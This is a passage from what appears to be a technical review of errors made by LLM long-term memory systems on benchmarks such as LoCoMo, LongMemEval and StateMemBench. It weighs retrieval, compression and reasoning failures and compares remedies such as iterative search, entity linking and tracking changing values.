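| LazyMem (4B compressor) | LoCoMo | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 (compression) |
| ETAMem | LongMemEval-S | 85 | 13 | 87 | – |
| MERA | LongMemEval-S | 31 | 3 | 87 | 10 |
| Chain-of-Memory | LongMemEval-S | 118 | 25 | 75 | – |
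| LazyMem (4B compressor) | LongMemEval-S | 15 | 0 | 13 | 87 (compression) |

On LongMemEval-S, retrieval accounts for a quarter of the errors at most. On LoCoMo, its share ranges from 27% to 60%.

### Missing evidence

Counting questions show most clearly how a retrieval failure produces a wrong answer. In one LongMemEval question, the user asks how many types of citrus fruit they have used in cocktail recipes. ETAMem retrieved 75% of the listed evidence, including mentions of orange and lemon, but missed a session about a daiquiri with fresh lime juice. It answered "two", correctly counting the fruits it had found.

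ETAMem retrieved only part of the evidence for five of LongMemEval's 133 multi-session questions, and it got all five wrong. But it got another 23 wrong after retrieving all the evidence listed for them.

LoCoMo's multi-hop questions are more forgiving. The percentages that Qian and colleagues publish correspond to these counts:

- With all the listed evidence, ETAMem answered 82 of 95 questions correctly (86%).
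- With part of it, 131 of 152 (86%).
- With none of it, 13 of 35 (37%).

Retrieving only part of the listed evidence made no measurable difference, so the 60.4% overstates how many errors complete retrieval would prevent. Some of these questions probably need less evidence than is listed for them. The grading may also have been lenient, because the judge was told to accept any answer with the same "meaning/topic" as the reference, so an incomplete list could pass.

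A better test is to improve retrieval and see which answers change. Li and colleagues ran QEMem and NEMORI on the same stored memories, with Claude Opus 4.5 answering. NEMORI retrieved incomplete evidence, or none, for 31.2% of the LoCoMo questions, and those questions account for 98.2% of QEMem's net gain. The two systems did about equally well on questions where NEMORI retrieved all the evidence. LazyMem's annotators also traced most multi-hop errors on LoCoMo to retrieval. Retrieval therefore limits cross-session answers on this benchmark, though less often than a count of questions with incomplete evidence suggests.

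### Details lost before the model reads them

*ContextFact* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested storage without retrieval. It gave Qwen3.5-27B everything that each of seven memory systems had stored about a LoCoMo conversation, and compared the model's answers with those it gave after reading the original conversation. On single-hop questions, the model scored lower with every system's records than with the original text. Either the records lacked the necessary details, or they held them in a form the model could not use.

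This is the strongest evidence that storing loses answers, but it concerns single facts. A cross-session question needs several facts to survive storage, so storing probably loses more of these answers.

ETAMem stores short extracted facts and goes back to the original dialogue when the answering model replies that it has no information. Without this fallback, its accuracy on LongMemEval-S dropped from 83.0% to 74.2%. On LoCoMo it dropped by only 0.2 points, perhaps because LoCoMo's speakers exchange short messages, while LongMemEval's assistants write long replies that lose more detail in extraction. The fallback is unlikely to correct an incomplete count, because a model that has found only two of the citrus fruits it should count would probably answer "two" instead of replying that it has no information.

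LazyMem's results suggest why compression is particularly harmful when an answer spans sessions. The system keeps the original messages and compresses them only after the question arrives, so its losses occur between retrieval and answering and are not strictly storage failures. A small model reads the retrieved messages in groups of up to eight, drops those it judges irrelevant and shortens the rest. The system answered 25 of 27 multi-session questions correctly with a 32-billion-parameter compressor and 18 with a trained 4-billion-parameter one.

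Retrieval was the same in both runs. Three human annotators attributed all eleven multi-session errors, nine from the smaller model and two from the larger, to compression. The smaller model usually kept the right messages but cut details from them. These details looked minor in each message, but the answering model needed them when it combined the sessions.

The task is harder for a system that compresses sessions before it receives the question. Systems often lost conflicting preferences in SubtleMemory and conditional rules in MEME when storing them.

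### Wrong answers with the evidence at hand

Xu and colleagues classified 88 of Chain-of-Memory's 118 errors on LongMemEval as reasoning failures. Of these, 27 involved dates or the order of events, 26 counting and combining, 15 preferences the user had only implied, 12 outdated values, and 8 invented details. In the counting errors, the model tended to include items the user had mentioned but not acquired.

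They also ran a test that didn't require classifying errors, in which they gave the answering model only the annotated evidence, about 350 tokens per question. With Qwen3-32B, the number of correct answers rose from 382 to 409 out of 500. This removed a net 27 of the 118 errors, or 23%, close to the 25.4% that Xu and colleagues had labelled as retrieval failures.

However, 15 of those 27 were multi-session questions. On the 133 questions of that type, clean evidence reduced errors from 40 to 25 with Qwen3-32B (38%) and from 46 to 23 with GPT-4o-mini (50%). The headline figure of 74.6% therefore understates how much multi-session questions depend on finding and isolating the evidence. On questions about time, Qwen3-32B answered only two more correctly with clean evidence.

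The evidence-only test both supplies missing facts and removes distractors. Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of distractors by comparing accuracy with the full history to accuracy with only the sessions that contain evidence. The model had all the evidence in both cases. Removing the other sessions raised accuracy on multi-session, multi-hop and temporal questions by 4.6 to 17.4 points, depending on the benchmark and model. Some apparent reasoning errors are therefore failures to find the relevant facts among irrelevant sessions, as MEMLENS's oracle test also suggested.

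Other errors remain even with better search. Deng and colleagues tested MERA on 101 LongMemEval questions with several planners, the models that decide what to search for next. Training the small planner raised multi-session accuracy by 29.5 points. But with every planner, trained or not, the system answered seven to nine multi-session questions incorrectly even though it had found supporting evidence. If the 101 questions have the same mix of types as the full benchmark, about 27 are multi-session, and the system failed on a quarter to a third of those despite finding evidence. Deng and colleagues caution that a language model assigned some of the labels.

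### Losing track of a changing value

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* that many failures of this kind share a cause, which they call state drift. In state drift, the model has the relevant facts in its prompt but acts on an outdated or incomplete version of them.

To look for drift without retrieval errors, they used LongMemEval's oracle setting and asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions of the multi-session, temporal and knowledge-update types. The model got 36 wrong. Judges from two model families both classed 16 of these as drift, including 10 of the 14 multi-session failures. The true share is probably lower, because human annotators assigned the label less often than the judges. The definition of drift is also broad. A model that overlooks one purchase in its prompt has acted on an incomplete version of the facts, so the same mistake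 could count as drift here and as a counting error in Xu and colleagues' analysis.

Fan and colleagues then built StateMemBench, a benchmark in which a program computes both the right answer and the one a careless reader would give. Suppose a user says the hotel should take half of the trip's budget, calculates that as $1,000, and later raises the total budget to $3,000. The hotel budget is now $1,500, but a model that looks for a stated figure will find $1,000. The benchmark has 234 scenarios and 322 questions, and each scenario states its dependencies explicitly, so the model doesn't have to guess them.

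The shorter histories have 18 sessions but only about 3,000 tokens. With the whole history in its prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 13.2% of the questions about them correctly. Over all 322 questions, it scored 14.9% and gave the careless reader's answer 64% of the time. Retrieval can't have caused these errors. But Fan and colleagues chose most of the scenarios because some simple shortcut fails on them, so the scores don't indicate how often models lose track of values in ordinary use. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which left little room to recalculate a budget.

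Fan and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps by running DeepSeek-V4-Flash with and without it on 50 LongMemEval questions. The model answered 42 questions correctly (84%) without reasoning and 38 (76%) with it. The reported p-value of 0.34 is consistent with seven answers changing from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. If reasoning made no difference and each of those ten changes was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 34% of the time.

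A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 4. This gives some reason to doubt that reasoning greatly improves this model's answers to this kind of question, but it doesn't show that reasoning does harm or rule out a small benefit. The result also doesn't carry over easily to other tasks. On MEME, a prompt to work through the dependencies step by step helped several systems, so what a model reasons about may matter more than whether it reasons at length.

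### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they label the same errors differently. Qian and colleagues count the answer of two citrus fruits as a retrieval failure. Under MEMLENS's rules, it could count as a reasoning error, because the system had found more than half of the evidence. LazyMem's annotators assigned each error to the first stage that failed and had a category for compression. In a study without that category, the 13 compression errors on LongMemEval would have looked like reasoning errors, because retrieval had found the evidence.

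The question sets also differ. Deng and colleagues included LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions, while Qian and colleagues left them out. A model that finds the listed passage but accepts the question's false premise has, by definition, made a reasoning error. MERA did worst on adversarial questions, so they could account for many of its 416 reasoning errors on LoCoMo.

The share of errors attributed to retrieval or reasoning also depends on how good the retriever is. Suppose a system makes eight retrieval errors and eight reasoning errors. If a better search removes seven of the retrieval errors, reasoning's share rises from 50% to 89%, although the model reasons no worse. Something like this probably happened with MERA, which found 98.9% of the listed evidence on LongMemEval-S but only 80.5% on LoCoMo.

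LoCoMo's evidence is harder to find, according to Deng and colleagues, because there is more of it. They report an average of three to four turns per question, compared with about 1.5 for LongMemEval-S. Those averages are hard to reconcile with the counts by Li and colleagues and *ActMem*, in which most LoCoMo questions need only one turn and LongMemEval questions average almost two evidence sessions. The explanation fits better when only cross-session questions are considered. ETAMem retrieved only part of the evidence for 54% of LoCoMo's multi-hop questions, compared with 4% of LongMemEval's multi-session questions.

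LongMemEval's unrelated distractors also make its evidence easier to find, so its error counts are a poor measure of how often retrieval fails for someone who talks about the same few subjects every week.

A stronger answering model makes fewer reasoning errors. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 86.5% of the multi-session questions correctly after reading the full LongMemEval-S history, while GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B answered 82.7% and 81.2% when given only the evidence. Most of the error studies used these smaller and older models, so their results probably overstate the share of errors that come from answering in current systems. Yadav's results with Qwen 3.8 27B support this. Adding distractors lowered its score on multi-session questions but not on single facts, which points to the choice of evidence rather than the model's reasoning.

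### When extracted facts help

The benchmarks also conflict on whether a system should store extracted facts or original text. Extracted facts helped with LongMemEval's multi-session questions in Wu and colleagues' tests, but on UTILMEM they did far worse than the original text.

LazyMem's comparison of memory systems shows both effects in one experiment. All the systems below used Qwen3-32B to answer the same LongMemEval questions. LightMem and StructMem build their memories before they receive the question.

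| Memory | Multi-session, correct of 27 | Stated by the assistant, correct of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 original messages | 17 | 11 |
| 50 original messages | 14 | 11 |
| Mem0 | 18 | 7 |
| LightMem | 22 | 3 |
| StructMem | 22 | 4 |
| LazyMem, 32B compressor | 25 | 11 |

LightMem and StructMem did better than the original messages when the answer combined facts about the user, but much worse when the answer depended on something the assistant had said. The samples are small, but the second difference is far too large to be due to chance.

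The extraction instructions explain much of this. ETAMem's prompt for LongMemEval directs the model to extract personal facts about the speaker. If a message is mainly a task, a puzzle or a question and answer, the model should write only one line saying that the speaker discussed the topic. Such instructions preserve a fact like "the user bought two ferns" but reduce a page of explanation to a few words.

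Most LongMemEval multi-session questions are about facts users stated about themselves, while many UTILMEM requests depend on explanations given in earlier sessions. For example, a student who wants a study guide needs what the tutor said about each topic. Mem0's UTILMEM scores follow the same pattern, as they were higher in mental health and finance, where users talk mostly about themselves, than in learning and company reports.

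Extracted facts also help by shortening the prompt. The model did slightly worse on multi-session questions with 50 original messages than with 20, although the larger set contained more evidence. LazyMem's larger compressor started from the same 50 messages, added their neighbours, removed anything irrelevant to the question, and reached 25 of 27. A system can therefore benefit from short, uniform facts without discarding anything beforehand by extracting them after receiving the question.

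On this reading, the two benchmarks are compatible. Facts help with finding evidence and counting, and the original text is necessary for anything the extraction step left out. Wu and colleagues' best design already combined them. ETAMem's results are consistent with this. It scored 83.0% on LongMemEval-S using facts with the fallback, 80.6% when Qian and colleagues replaced the facts with whole dialogue turns, and 74.2% when they kept the facts but removed the fallback.

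### Remedies for retrieval

The table gives the gains that developers measured in 2026 on questions that combine several facts. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Remedy | System and answering model | Questions | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking for gaps in the evidence | QEMem, Claude Opus 4.5 | LoCoMo multi-hop (282) | 70.9 (NEMORI, same memories) | 88.3 |
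| Filtering retrieved messages | LazyMem, Qwen3-32B | LongMemEval multi-session (27) | 52 (50 messages, unfiltered) | 93 |
| Arranging retrieved messages in chains | Chain-of-Memory, Qwen3-32B | LongMemEval multi-session (133) | 59.4 (20 messages, no chains) | 69.9 |
| Recording replaced values | StateMem, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | StateMemBench (322) | 14.9 (full history) | 36.3 |

QEMem first has a model list what the question requires, including whether the answer depends on facts from several memories. If it does, the system retrieves more. It searches episode summaries, extracted facts and original turns, then records each useful finding on a "ViewCard" with the claim, its role in the answer, its date and a quotation from the source. The model then judges whether the cards are sufficient. If they aren't, it describes what is missing and searches for that.

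These steps raised the share of questions with complete evidence from 68.8% to 92.8%. The original wording also matters. QEMem's prompts contained every supporting turn verbatim for 72.0% of multi-hop questions, compared with 1.8% for NEMORI's. Li and colleagues also compared the full system with a version that used the same retrieval method and amount of text but answered directly. The full system scored 5.7 points higher overall, about half of its 10.7-point lead over NEMORI, so broader retrieval and the later steps each seem to contribute.

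A sufficiency check works best when the model can name what is missing, such as a parcel's arrival date. When the model is counting items, nothing indicates that one is missing, so QEMem's larger retrieval limit probably helps with counts more than the check does.

MERA searches repeatedly, and Deng and colleagues trained its planner to look for what earlier rounds had missed. Let x be the share of the still-missing evidence that a search finds, and p the share of all the evidence found before it. The reward is

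x[1 + p(1 − x)]

A search that returns only known evidence has x = 0 and receives no reward. The second term gives extra reward for partial progress late in the search, when most of the evidence has already been found. A trained planner with 0.6 billion parameters led to more correct answers than an untrained one with 30 billion, by about four points on both LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S.

Later rounds raised the share of listed evidence found from 84.9% to 98.9% on LongMemEval-S. On LoCoMo, at least 92% of the improvement after the first round came by the fifth. The extra rounds take time. MERA averaged 48 seconds per question, which is slow for a chat, on a server handling up to 32 questions at once.

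ContextFact links sessions in advance to try to reduce the need for repeated searching. For each session, a language model records facts with the context needed to understand them, and lists the people, places, projects and objects they concern. The system then matches these entities across sessions, using the original dialogue to merge duplicates and separate different things that share a name. To answer a question, it retrieves facts, looks up the entities they concern, and retrieves other facts about those entities.

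In the Lisbon example, the session about the conference would bring up the sister's move without a second search.

With Qwen3.5-27B, ContextFact scored 86.5% on LoCoMo and 91.0% on LongMemEval-S, each about two points above Memora, the best of the other systems tested. ContextFact also used about a fifth as much evidence text. Huang and colleagues report that giving the model complete entity records improved multi-hop accuracy more than giving it additional facts did. Such records help with counting purchases only if the system groups all the purchases under one entity, which is less natural for ferns and lavender than for facts about a city.

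*SAGE* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph for a similar purpose and trains the component that writes it on feedback from retrieval. When SAGE replaced the built-in retrieval of MemOS, Memobase and Zep, their overall LongMemEval accuracy rose by 7.4 to 9.6 points. These gains cover all question types, so the gain on multi-session questions could be larger or smaller.

### Remedies for answering

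Chain-of-Memory doesn't search again. It takes the 20 messages closest to the question and arranges them into chains, starting from the best matches. To extend a chain C for a question q, it picks the message m with the highest value of

cos(m, q) × cos(m, C)

where cos measures how similar two embeddings are. The next message must resemble both the question and the chain so far. The chain ends when the best available score falls below half of the previous one.

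Every message comes from the original 20, so this method can't recover evidence that retrieval missed. The gain of 10.5 points on LongMemEval's multi-session questions must come from what the model reads and in what order. The formula can also underrate a message needed for a chain of facts. The message about the sister's move has little in common with a question about a conference, so its first factor is low, and that pulls down the product however well the message fits the chain. The benefit is less certain on LoCoMo. With GPT-4o-mini, Chain-of-Memory scored 48.9% on multi-hop questions, while retrieving whole sessions scored 52.0%.

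Fan and colleagues built StateMem to handle values that change. A language model reads each turn and records facts, constraints and decisions as separate items, with links to the items they depend on. When a new statement replaces an old value, the system marks the old one as superseded and hides it from the answering model. It then flags everything that depended on the old value, so that the model can recalculate it.

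On StateMemBench with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, recording the items alone gave 17.4%, and marking superseded values raised this to 29.8%. An instruction to recalculate also helped. The dependency flags did not help, as StateMem scored 36.3% with them and 37.3% without. This is some evidence against storing dependencies, which StateGraph's results had supported. However, StateMem's flags only warn the model, while StateGraph withdraws the facts.

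Storing explicit state does little to help a model total facts across sessions. On LongMemEval questions that require collecting facts from several sessions, StateMem came within a few points of the same model reading the full history but did not beat it. StateMem helped more on temporal questions, answering 62.4% correctly, compared with 39.1% for the model reading the full history.

Fan and colleagues also reduced the method to a single prompt that can be added to another memory system. Before answering, the model lists every value that the relevant quantity has had, in order, and then applies fixed rules, such as that later statements replace earlier ones. On 60 StateMemBench questions, this raised the scores of six memory and retrieval systems by 32 to 67 points. Much of that gain came from extra text, because the prompt also included the full transcript. Compared with a control prompt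 that had the same transcript and length of notes but no instruction to trace values, tracing added 15 to 32 points. Fan and colleagues wrote the rules to counter the failures that StateMemBench tests, so the prompt should help less with ordinary questions.
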